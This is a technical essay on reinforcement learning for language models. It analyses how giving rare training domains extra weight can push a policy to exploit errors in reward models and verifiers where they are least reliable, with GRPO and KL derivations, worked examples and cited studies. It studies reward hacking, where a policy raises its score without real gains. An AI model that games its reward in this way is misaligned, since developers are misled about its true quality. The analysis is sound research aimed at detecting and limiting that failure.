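# Upweighting Sparse Data and Reward Hacking Where Reward Models Are Least Reliable

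## Rare domains, imperfect rewards and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually run this stage on many domains at once, such as mathematics, code, medicine and conversation in dozens of languages. Some domains have far fewer examples than others, and developers often give these domains extra weight so that the common ones do not dominate training.

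The benefit of giving rare domains extra weight depends on how accurately a model's outputs are scored there. Many scoring systems are trained on data, and they may have the fewest examples in the domains that developers want to favor. A model in training also tends to drift towards whatever its scoring system overrates. Extra weight on rare domains might therefore push a model hardest where its scores are least reliable. This is plausible, but it combines several claims, any of which could be false.

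### From prompt to update

The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Each training step draws a batch of prompts, samples responses from the policy, scores them with a reward model or a verifier, and updates the policy to make the higher-scoring responses more likely.

A reward model is a second language model that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers train it on human comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). For InstructGPT, the early OpenAI assistant described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. They agreed with one another about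 73% of the time, so the labels were noisy.

The usual fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{the observed choice})$$

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, and so predicts that people choose A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. In the second case, training lowers A's score relative to B's. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss. Comparisons therefore determine the ranking of answers to one prompt, but they do not make a score of 7 on a tax question equivalent to a 7 on a poem.

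A verifier is an automatic check that marks a response right or wrong, usually as 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes verifiers that match a final answer against a key, verifiers that run a program against tests, and language models that judge a response against a reference. A verifier can reward a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

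Many current training runs turn these grades into an update through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers each prompt several times, 64 times in that work, and each response receives an "advantage" that measures it against its group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Here *r* is the response's reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

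If one of four responses is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are wrong but the verifier passes one by mistake, the advantages are the same, and the update reinforces that wrong response as strongly as it would a right one. If all four get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing through its reward.

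During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the policy before this training began. A coefficient, beta, sets the strength of the penalty. In the form that InstructGPT used, the penalty on a response is beta times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability. With beta at 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, a response that has doubled in probability loses about 0.03 points of reward.

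### Reward hacking and the two senses of coverage

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the true reward is the quality the developer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through its errors, without a matching gain in the true reward. Some researchers require the true reward to fall, a stricter definition that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also cites. The looser definition also covers a model whose score rises while its true quality stays the same.

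Good average accuracy does not rule out reward hacking. Liu and colleagues point out that the error that matters is the error on the responses optimization selects. A reward model can be right about nearly everything the labelers compared and still overrate one odd style of answer, which is enough for a policy to exploit. Wang and colleagues describe how this usually happens. Early in training, higher scores go with better answers, but strong optimization later moves the policy toward kinds of responses that the reward model's training data barely covered.

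The reward model's training data can be sparse in those regions in two ways. It can lack coverage of prompts, as when a reward model fitted to English comparisons is used on Swahili prompts. It can also lack coverage of responses. A reward model trained on thousands of Swahili prompts may still be unreliable if the policy now answers them in a way that no labeler judged. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) call these failures prompt shift and response shift in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*.

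Unfamiliar responses can reduce a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports that translating the prompts of an English summarization test into other languages lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%, while translating only the responses lowered it to 65.7%. The mismatch is artificial, since few people ask in English for a summary in French, but it shows that familiar prompts do not guarantee reliable scores.

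Training itself reduces how well the data covers the policy's responses. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the reward model had less relevant data as the policy changed. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that in the extreme case, where the learned score of a response outside the data can grow without limit, the policy ends up putting all its probability on that response, even with a KL penalty. It also shows that training can succeed without data on every possible response if the scores are bounded.

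Verifiers also have both kinds of gaps. An answer key may include a question while the matching rules accept only some ways of writing the answer, so that "0.5" is marked wrong when the key has "1/2".

### Why developers rebalance

Training a policy on several domains maximizes a weighted sum of the expected rewards from each domain. In the notation of *Harmony in Diversity* (2026), each domain *d* has its own verifier *R*, and its expected reward is multiplied by its sampling weight α. If the weights are proportional to data set size, the large domains supply most of the updates.

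Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, measured how much that hurts performance. They trained a small model with GRPO on 4,000 prompts and varied the mix of domains. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the model scored 16.6% when that domain made up three quarters of the prompts, 14.9% at one quarter, and around 14% at one twelfth. These gaps are modest. Every skewed mix also gave a slightly lower average across the tests than the balanced one.

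The remedy from Zhou and colleagues multiplies each reward by a factor that grows as the domain's share of the prompts shrinks. A domain with 8.3% of the prompts gets a weight of about 2.6 in the mildest version and about 12 in the strongest, while a domain with 75% gets about 0.85 and 1.3. Standard GRPO would cancel this factor because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 3, 0, 0 and 0 yield the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. Zhou and colleagues therefore dropped that division.

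Upweighting multiplies a domain's reward or loss in this way, while upsampling draws its prompts more often. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), which covers the earlier text-prediction stage of training, distinguishes how much of a domain a model sees from how strongly errors in that domain affect the update. Upsampling ordinarily increases both, whereas upweighting increases only the effect of errors.

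A domain's share of the prompts is a poor predictor of its share of the update. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) sampled tasks equally, yet squared gradients (the size of the push on the model's parameters) were up to 15 times larger for code than for a mathematics set, even though code showed some of the smallest learning gains. *Open-MOPD* (2026) trains a model to imitate several teachers. Instruction-following made up about 20% of its prompts but only 1% of the tokens used in the update.

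Hard domains also fall behind because, as *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) stresses, groups with identical rewards yield no gradient, and some tasks produce many more such groups than others. The recipe in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) monitors the mix of completed responses and upweights any domain that falls below its target share, partly because responses in some domains take longer to generate and grade.

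### Three places to favor a rare domain

A developer can give a rare domain more weight when fitting the reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss averages over comparisons, so a language with 1% of the comparisons contributes 1% of the loss. Multiplying that language's loss makes the model fit those few labels more closely, but it adds no information about answers that nobody compared. Repetition can also cause overfitting. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass when its developers shuffled the pairs from each ranking into one pool, so that the same response came up in several updates.

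The claim mainly concerns the weight a domain gets in policy training. A larger multiplier, or more frequent prompts, pushes the policy harder towards whatever the scorer rates highly in that domain, without changing the scorer. How much further the policy moves depends partly on the KL penalty.

Favoring the domain when collecting new labels is different, because labels improve the score itself. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance of one outcome. This product is 0.25 when both outcomes are equally likely and about 0.05 when the reward model is 95% sure. Other things equal, labels are therefore most informative where the reward model is undecided.

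Fresh labels can also fill gaps in the responses that the data covers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that answers sampled from intermediate policies should represent the eventual policy much better than the original data set does. DeepSeekMath's iterative version likewise keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, with 10% of older data mixed in. New labels may therefore fix the same problem that extra weight in policy training makes worse. A study that adds new labels and extra weight at once cannot show which of them produced the result.

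### What "rare" can mean

A domain may have few policy prompts, few reward labels or few correct answers, but it won't necessarily lack all three. Arithmetic in a language with few speakers may have few prompts, yet a checker that compares integers works as well there as in English. Contract drafting may have many prompts but very few qualified labelers. InstructGPT's data was over 96% English, so other languages were probably short of both prompts and labels.

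Olympiad mathematics can have many prompts and a sound answer key while the policy almost never succeeds. If the policy is right 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one. With a perfect verifier, those groups provide no training signal, so upweighting them has no effect. If the verifier also passes 2% of wrong answers, about two thirds of all rewarded responses are wrong. On problems that the policy solves half the time, the same verifier would make only 2% of rewarded responses wrong. A shortage of correct responses can therefore corrupt the training signal even when there are enough labels.

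### The claim in three parts

The first premise is that errors are larger where data are thin. Statistics gives some reason to expect this, since a simple model fitted to one domain alone has about ten times the standard error when it has a hundredth of the comparisons. But reward models also draw on language knowledge that all domains share, which may make up for much of the missing data. Audits that find lower accuracy in sparsely labeled domains would support the premise, and experiments that find the same effect when only the number of labels varies would support it more strongly. Accuracy that stays steady as labels decrease would count against it, as would errors that follow some other cause. Gupta and Joshi already give reason to doubt the premise for verifiers, because they conclude that whether a checker wrongly accepts or rejects depends on what it tests and who built it.

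The claim that upweighting a domain raises pressure there can be false. Pressure here means how strongly training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses. The natural test compares two runs that differ only in the weight. In the upweighted domain, the run with the heavier weight should depart further from the reference model or gain proxy reward faster. A nominal weight that never affects the update would count as evidence against the claim, and Ramesh and colleagues describe this problem in tasks with many zero-gradient groups.

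The remaining part of the claim is that sparse data and extra weight together concentrate reward hacking in the rare domain and do measurable harm. Testing this requires runs that vary both the weight and the reliability of the training score, with true reward measured independently of that score and reported by domain. The claim gains support if the gap between the training score and true reward widens most when the weight is high and the score is unreliable, while true reward stalls or falls. If true reward in the rare domain keeps rising with the weight despite an unreliable score, that is evidence against the claim.

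Updates from other domains can damage performance in a rare domain, which can look like reward hacking, but then the rare domain's proxy reward should tend to fall too. A scorer can also make many errors that the policy cannot trigger. The dangerous errors are exploitable ones, false positives that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce the behavior that triggers them. Zhou and colleagues used exact-match rewards in all their experiments, so their results cannot settle the matter, and they list learned, noisy rewards among the open questions.

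## Theory: how a domain weight changes pressure on the reward

The effect of giving a rare domain a weight of 3 depends mostly on whether the weight multiplies the KL penalty as well as the reward. Weighting only the reward can push the trained policy much further from its starting point in that domain, while weighting both can leave the endpoint of training unchanged.

### The best policy for one prompt

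For a single prompt *x*, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over the same responses, of the logarithm of π/π_ref. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and positive otherwise. The best policy is

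$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Each response's reference probability gets multiplied by *e* to the power *r*/β, and Z(x) is the number that makes the results add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r = β ln(π\*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

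The first part does not depend on the policy. The second part is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof along these lines and notes that the formula is old. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, correct answers earn 1, and β is 1. The best policy is then correct 23% of the time. If β is one third, it is correct 69% of the time, because the odds of a rewarded response rise by a factor of 20 instead of 2.7. The same formula applies to a wrong answer that a verifier passes by mistake.

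### Three ways to apply a weight

A real run adds up this objective over many prompts. Suppose for now that the policy is fully flexible, meaning that it can change its responses to one prompt without affecting its responses to any other. The sum then splits into a separate problem for each prompt, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out in its own proof of the formula. A developer who wants to favor a domain by a factor *w* has three options:

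| Method | Contribution of a prompt in the domain | Best policy is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Weight reward and penalty together | w × (reward − β × KL) | π_ref × exp(r/β) |
| Upsample | reward − β × KL, counted w times as often | π_ref × exp(r/β) |
| Weight the reward alone | w × reward − β × KL | π_ref × exp(wr/β) |

Multiplying a prompt's whole objective by 3 triples the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Drawing the prompt three times as often has the same effect. The task weights that Ramesh and colleagues use work this way because they multiply the expected reward after the KL penalty is subtracted.

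Weighting the reward alone makes the policy train as if its KL coefficient were β/*w*, because the objective *w* × reward − β × KL equals *w* times (reward − (β/*w*) × KL). *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) applies this equivalence to each prompt separately. The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to the coefficient, so raising the reward or lowering the coefficient by the same factor gives the same result. A weight of 3 on the reward cubes the factor by which each response's probability changes before normalization. If β is 1 and a scorer overrates one of two equally good responses by 1 point, the overrated response's probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 without the weight and 20 with it.

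Two training runs with the same nominal weight can put very different pressure on the scorer, depending on where the code applies the weight. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes the KL penalty in the reward. Multiplying that combined reward scales both the score and the penalty, while multiplying the raw score before subtracting the penalty scales only the score. GRPO usually keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss, so multiplying the reward doesn't change the penalty. The domain weights of Zhou and colleagues also scale only the reward.

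Some developers set the KL coefficient directly for each domain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, reports that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. Mathematics has unusually dependable checkers. In a domain with a poor reward model, weakening or removing the penalty would be equivalent to putting a large weight on that model's unreliable scores.

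### Why weights matter even when the optimum stays put

Upsampling a domain, or weighting its reward and penalty together, would be harmless to a fully flexible policy that trained forever. Actual training stops early, and the weight affects how far the policy has moved on each domain by then. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that weights had a large effect on classifiers early in training, but after enough passes over the data, most weights between 1:256 and 256:1 made no visible difference. A standard regularization penalty restored some of the effect. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies the early effect in a simplified mathematical model. Both papers cover fixed labels, not a policy that generates its own data, but a reinforcement learning run of a few hundred steps is probably in the early regime.

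The weight's effect on speed matters most when there is no penalty (β = 0), which Matrenok and colleagues describe as common practice in training with verifiers. The best policy for a prompt then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the weight affects only how soon the policy gets there. Where several responses tie for the top score, the outcome depends on the starting policy. In the model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start. A false positive with a full score counts as valid in such a run.

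Real policies also share their parameters across prompts. For example, a policy might be able to learn only one typical answer length, when 200 words would score best in the common domain and 600 in the rare one. If the score falls off equally fast on either side of each ideal, equal weights lead to a compromise of 400 words, and a weight of 3 on the rare domain moves it to 500. The weight changes the endpoint even though it multiplies everything. The size of a domain's gradients works like a hidden weight. Wu and colleagues measured squared gradients up to 33 times larger for simple arithmetic than for harder mathematics, and they compare this to giving arithmetic a learning rate 5.7 times higher. Nominal weights are applied on top of such differences. With the common Adam optimizer, only the relative size of the nominal weights matters, because Adam cancels any change in the overall scale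 of the loss.

Domains may also share a KL budget. Developers sometimes cap how far the policy may move on average, either with a hard limit or by stopping training when the average divergence reaches a set value. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the training problem with a single limit on the KL divergence averaged over all prompts. Any divergence that one domain uses is then unavailable to the others. Even upsampling changes the optimum under such a limit if the average runs over the training prompts, because a new mix of prompts changes how much movement the limit allows.

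A rare domain often has few prompts, so upsampling it means repeating them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?* that upsampling and loss weighting give identical gradients over a full data set, but that weighting gives noisier gradients over small random batches. If a domain makes up 1% of the prompts, about 28% of batches of 128 contain none of it, and in the rest a large weight amplifies the gradient from the few prompts present, usually one or two. In the paper's translation experiments, models trained with upsampling learned faster but overfitted the language with less data more easily.

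In reinforcement learning, the policy samples new responses each time a prompt is repeated, so it has more chances to trigger a scoring error. If it triggers a given error once in 1,000 responses and samples 64 responses per visit to the prompt, its chance of triggering the error at least once is 6% in one visit and 44% over nine. The actual chance over nine visits could be higher or lower, since the policy changes between them.

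### How GRPO cancels a reward weight

Standard GRPO cancels a reward multiplier because the group's mean *m* and standard deviation *s* grow by the same factor as the rewards:

$$\frac{wr - wm}{ws} = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Matrenok and colleagues derive this for their own prompt weights, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) uses the same fact for positive scaling in general. To have an effect, the weight must multiply the advantage after the division, or the developer must drop the division, as Zhou and colleagues did. If the loss includes a KL penalty, the developer can instead lower its coefficient to β/*w* in that domain.

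The division already weights each prompt by 1/*s*, so applying the domain weight after it does not exactly reproduce the optimum in the table. For right-or-wrong rewards, *s* is the square root of p(1 − p), where *p* is the fraction of the group that the verifier passed. A prompt with one pass in 64 responses therefore gets a weight of about 8 from the division, and a prompt with 32 passes gets a weight of 2. These weights change as the policy improves, so β/*w* is only a rough guide to pressure in standardized GRPO.

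The division can also magnify scoring errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise. When several responses are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise. Dividing by that small spread turns trivial differences into advantages of ordinary size. Removing the division improved results where rewards were noisy and finely graded, but made little difference in mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

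Removing the division can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time. Removing the division lowered this to 0% over five runs, though average accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. The experiment combined two rewards within each prompt, so the result may have little bearing on domain weights, but it shows that developers cannot assume the division is safe to remove.

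### A Gaussian example

The effect of a weight on true reward and on error is easiest to see in a case we can solve exactly. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward *t* plus an error ε, and that *t* and ε are independent and normally distributed across the reference policy's responses to a prompt. Gao and colleagues use this setup as the simplest example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

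With a reward weight *w*, the best policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp((w/β)(t + ε)). This factor splits into one part that depends on *t* and another that depends on ε, so the two tilt separately. To find the size of each shift, write *a* for w/β. The logarithm of the average of exp(*at*) is *a* times the mean of *t* plus *a*²/2 times its variance, a standard fact about normal variables that *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) also relies on. The slope of this expression in *a* is the mean of *t* under the new policy. The mean therefore moves by *a* times the variance, and likewise for the error:

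$$\text{true gain} = \frac{w}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}(t), \qquad \text{overestimation} = \frac{w}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

In this example, the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 in both domains, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the common domain and 1.5 in the rare one. Overestimation is the part of the rise in proxy reward that comes from error. The last column gives the KL divergence from the reference, which here is (w/β)² times half the variance of the proxy.

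| Domain | w/β | True gain | Overestimation | Rise in proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| Common | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 5.6 |
| Rare | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 1.6 |
| Rare | 3 | 3 | 6.75 | 9.75 | 14.6 |

Tripling the weight in the rare domain raises overestimation from 2.25 to 6.75 and the real gain from 1 to 3. A developer who watched only the training score would see a gain of 9.75, more than three times the real one. Independent Gaussian error inflates the score but never makes the policy worse, so large errors and a heavy weight are not enough by themselves to do harm. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their version of the example, and note that some other kind of error must have caused the declines in true reward in their experiments. The next section covers that kind of error.

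The bottom row of the table is also hard to believe, because it requires an average response whose score the reference policy would beat only about once in 30 million attempts, and real scores are unlikely to stay normally distributed that far out. The result is more reliable under light optimization. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that when a policy optimizes a bounded reward very lightly, the gain is approximately the strength of the tilt times the variance of the reward, whatever the shape of the distribution.

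Standardized GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the proxy scores, which is 1.8 in the rare domain and 1.1 in the common one. This cuts the relative pressure on the rare domain to 62% of what it would otherwise be, so a weight of 3 applied afterwards works like a relative weight of about 1.9. In this example, the division partly protects the domain with the noisier scores, and dropping it to make a weight effective removes that protection. When the rare domain's scores cluster more tightly than the common domain's, the division instead raises the relative pressure on the rare domain.

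Under a fixed KL budget, upweighting the rare domain can reduce the average true gain even with this mild kind of error. Suppose the rare domain makes up 10% of the prompts, and the average divergence is held at the level it has when w/β is 1 everywhere. A weight of 3 on the rare domain's reward raises the pressure there by only 80%, because keeping to the budget requires a stronger KL penalty on all prompts. Pressure in the common domain drops by 40%. The rare domain's share of the total divergence rises from 22% to 72%, and the true gain averaged over all prompts falls from 1 to 0.72. If the developer instead upsamples the rare domain to half of the prompts and keeps the same limit on the training average, pressure falls by about 20% in both domains.

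Under such a limit, a developer gets the most true reward on average by setting each domain's pressure in inverse proportion to the variance of its proxy scores. The rare domain would then get 0.38 times the pressure of the common one. To justify even equal pressure, the developer would have to value a point of true reward 2.6 times as much in the rare domain as in the common one. That may well be reasonable, since the weight is often meant to serve neglected users, but the noisier the scores, the more average true reward the developer gives up.

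Aouad and colleagues reach a related conclusion about scarce labels, using a model in which the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Divergence beyond that budget cannot raise the ceiling on true gain. With 1,000 relevant comparisons, the budget is about 7.6. The rare domain's divergence in the Gaussian example is well below that when w/β is 1 and well above it when w/β is 3. The Gaussian example has no such ceiling because its error stays independent of true quality however hard the policy optimizes.

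### How large frequency weights get

The three versions of Zhou and colleagues' domain weight are ln(1 + 1/p), the square of that logarithm, and 1/p, where *p* is the domain's share of the prompts. For the shares in their skewed training mixes, these give:

| Share of prompts | Log | Squared log | Inverse frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.33 |
| 8.3% | 2.57 | 6.60 | 12.0 |
| Ratio, rare to common | 3.0 | 9.2 | 9.0 |

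The squared logarithm and the inverse frequency are almost equally aggressive at these shares only by coincidence. For a domain with 1% of the prompts, the logarithm would give a weight of 4.6, the squared logarithm 21, and the inverse frequency 100. The choice of formula therefore matters most for the rarest domains, where reward data may also be scarcest.

Inverse-frequency weights give every domain the same total weight in the update, since 8.3% of the prompts times 12.0 and 75% times 1.33 both come to 1. But when the weight multiplies the reward alone, it puts more pressure on the reward for rare prompts, which train with a coefficient of β/12, compared with β/1.33 for common prompts. This difference has no basis in the formula for the optimum, because the best response to a prompt does not depend on how many similar prompts are in the data. Upsampling the rare domain ninefold relative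 to the common one would balance the totals without changing either coefficient, but it would repeat the rare prompts more often. In the Gaussian example, if w/β is 1 in the common domain and nine times that in the rare domain, the reward is overestimated by 0.25 in the common domain and by about 20 in the rare one.

Some schemes also raise the weight on prompts that the policy seldom gets right. One version of the weights in Matrenok and colleagues is designed for getting at least one success in four attempts. It multiplies the reward by nearly 4 on prompts that even the optimized policy would almost never solve, and by 0.5 on prompts that it would solve half the time. Ramesh and colleagues adjust task weights during training. When they always favored the task with the lowest reward, nearly all the weight went to one task at a time. Such schemes measure difficulty with the same scorer that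 supplies the reward, so a verifier that rejects many correct answers makes a domain look hard and increases its weight.

False positives can also receive extra weight. Zhou and colleagues multiply the domain weight by a difficulty weight, which is roughly one divided by the fraction of responses that earned the reward. If all four responses to a rare-domain prompt are wrong but the verifier passes one, the difficulty weight is 4. With a log domain weight of 2.57, that wrong response gets an advantage of 7.7. A correct response to a common-domain prompt, where two of the four responses are correct, gets an advantage of 0.85.

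## Theory: when pressure on a faulty reward does harm

In the Gaussian example, a heavy weight inflated the scores in the noisy domain but still improved the policy, because the error was unrelated to true quality. A heavy weight does harm only when the errors favor worse responses. The weight changes the size of the reward's effect, but whether that effect is good or bad depends on the reward.

### The sign condition

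The best policy from the previous section multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(a(t + ε)), where *a* is w/β, *t* is the true reward and ε is the error. As *a* grows, the average true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[t]}{da} = \mathrm{Cov}(t,\, t+\varepsilon) = \mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Cov}(t,\varepsilon)$$

where the variance and covariance are those of the current policy's responses. More pressure therefore lowers true reward only if the covariance of the error with true reward is below minus the variance of true reward.

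If *t* and ε are jointly normal, pressure shifts their averages without changing their variances or covariance. The average true reward then rises or falls linearly with pressure. The table below uses the rare domain again, where the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 1.5, and shows results for different correlations between them.

| Correlation of error with true reward | Change in true reward, w/β = 1 | Change in true reward, w/β = 3 | Rise in proxy reward, w/β = 3 | Pairs of responses ranked correctly |
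|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +3 | 9.75 | 69% |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.75 | 5.25 | 56% |
| −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 2.55 | 43% |

The proxy reward rises in every row, even where the true reward falls. In the common domain, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the true reward rises whatever the correlation, because the covariance cannot fall below −0.5. Larger errors in a thinly covered domain make a loss of true reward possible but not certain.

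Under these assumptions, harm also requires the reward model to rank pairs of responses less accurately than a coin toss. A reward model that bad on ordinary responses would be easy to spot. Harm is more likely to arise when the covariance starts out favorable and changes as the policy moves.

### The same condition for a verifier

For responses that are either right or wrong, the condition depends on Youden's index, *J*, which is the verifier's true-positive rate (the share of right responses it passes) minus its false-positive rate (the share of wrong responses it passes). If the policy gives a wrong response with probability *b*, the covariance between being right and passing is *b*(1 − *b*)*J*, which has the same sign as *J*.

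Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. Good responses earn J more than bad ones on average. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, *s*, the gap in average advantage is J/s. Suppose that a single number *z* controls the probability of a bad response, with b = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small rise in *z* raises the log-probability of a bad response in proportion to 1 − b and lowers that of a good response in proportion to *b*. Multiplying these slopes by the advantages and averaging over responses gives an expected change in *z* of −b(1 − b)J/s. Since *b* changes by b(1 − b) for each unit of *z*, the law of motion with learning rate η is

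$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,[b(1-b)]^2$$

Everything in this expression except J is positive, as long as the policy gives both good and bad responses. If J is above zero, bad responses die out, and a less accurate verifier only slows the process. If J is zero, the average update is zero and the policy drifts at random. If J is below zero, bad responses take over. Rad and colleagues also show that allowing for many kinds of right and wrong responses adds a positive factor, which affects only the speed.

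A domain weight on the advantage works like a larger η in that domain, so it speeds up learning when J is positive and unlearning when J is negative. With a KL penalty, the policy settles at an error rate below the reference model's if J is positive and above it if J is negative. A larger reward weight moves this error rate further from the reference model's.

The speed of learning also depends on which kind of error the verifier makes, because *s* changes with the pass rate. Suppose 87% of responses are wrong and J is 0.3. A strict verifier that rejects 70% of right responses and passes no wrong ones gives J/s = 1.55. A lenient verifier that passes every right response and 70% of wrong ones gives 0.68. In large groups, the policy would start learning more than twice as fast with the strict verifier. The gap is smaller in small groups, because the strict verifier often passes nothing. When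 Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random in coding runs that started near 13% accuracy, accuracy reached 16.0% with the strict version and 14.6% with the lenient one. With a J of −0.1, it fell to 0.2%.

The law of motion assumes small steps, fresh samples from the current policy, groups large enough to average out chance, and prompts that do not interfere with one another. Its most important assumption is that the verifier's error rates depend only on whether a response is right. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors random, and call errors systematic if they depend on the prompt or the response, as when a verifier passes any answer that contains a certain keyword. A policy can learn to produce the keyword, which raises the false-positive rate during training, so J can start well above zero and end below it.

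*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction on natural errors, using test suites that were too lenient but still had a J above zero. As predicted, false positives did not increase in any of three model families. Their share shrank in one family but stayed flat in the other two, although the theory predicts that it should eventually vanish. The wrongly granted reward was concentrated on certain tasks, and close to half of it went to programs with real bugs.

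This concentration matters for rare domains because the average J can be high even when J is negative in a rare domain. A verifier with a J of 0.8 on 99% of prompts and −0.2 on the remaining 1% has an average J of 0.79. Giving that 1% a large weight would make the policy's accuracy on those prompts fall faster.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of a covariance that changes sign. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores without limit, even though extra length stops helping at some point.

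For example, let ℓ be an answer's length in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and suppose it is normally distributed. The reward model scores each answer as ℓ, while its true quality is ℓ − ℓ²/8. The policy that maximizes the training objective shifts the average length by m = w/β, which changes average true quality by m − m²/8. True quality peaks at m = 4, returns to its starting value at m = 8, and keeps falling. If w/β is 1, tripling the domain weight w raises the true gain from 0.9 to 1.9, but if w/β is already 3, tripling w turns a gain of 1.9 into a loss of 1.1.

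The KL divergence in this example is m²/2. Writing *d* for its square root, the true gain is √2 d − d²/4. This has the same shape as one of the two formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to measured curves in 2022:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(A - B\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(A - B \log d)$$

A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller models trained on its choices served as proxies. Best-of-n sampling draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *A* describes the early gain and *B* the later decline, and each method has its own values for both. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = A/(2B). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it at n = 60,000. They attribute most of *B* to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

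Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true score and reduced overoptimization, although *A* and *B* did not follow a simple formula in the number of comparisons. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one left the true score unchanged, while a single pass over four times as many improved it substantially. This suggests that giving scarce labels more weight when fitting a reward model is a poor substitute for collecting more of them.

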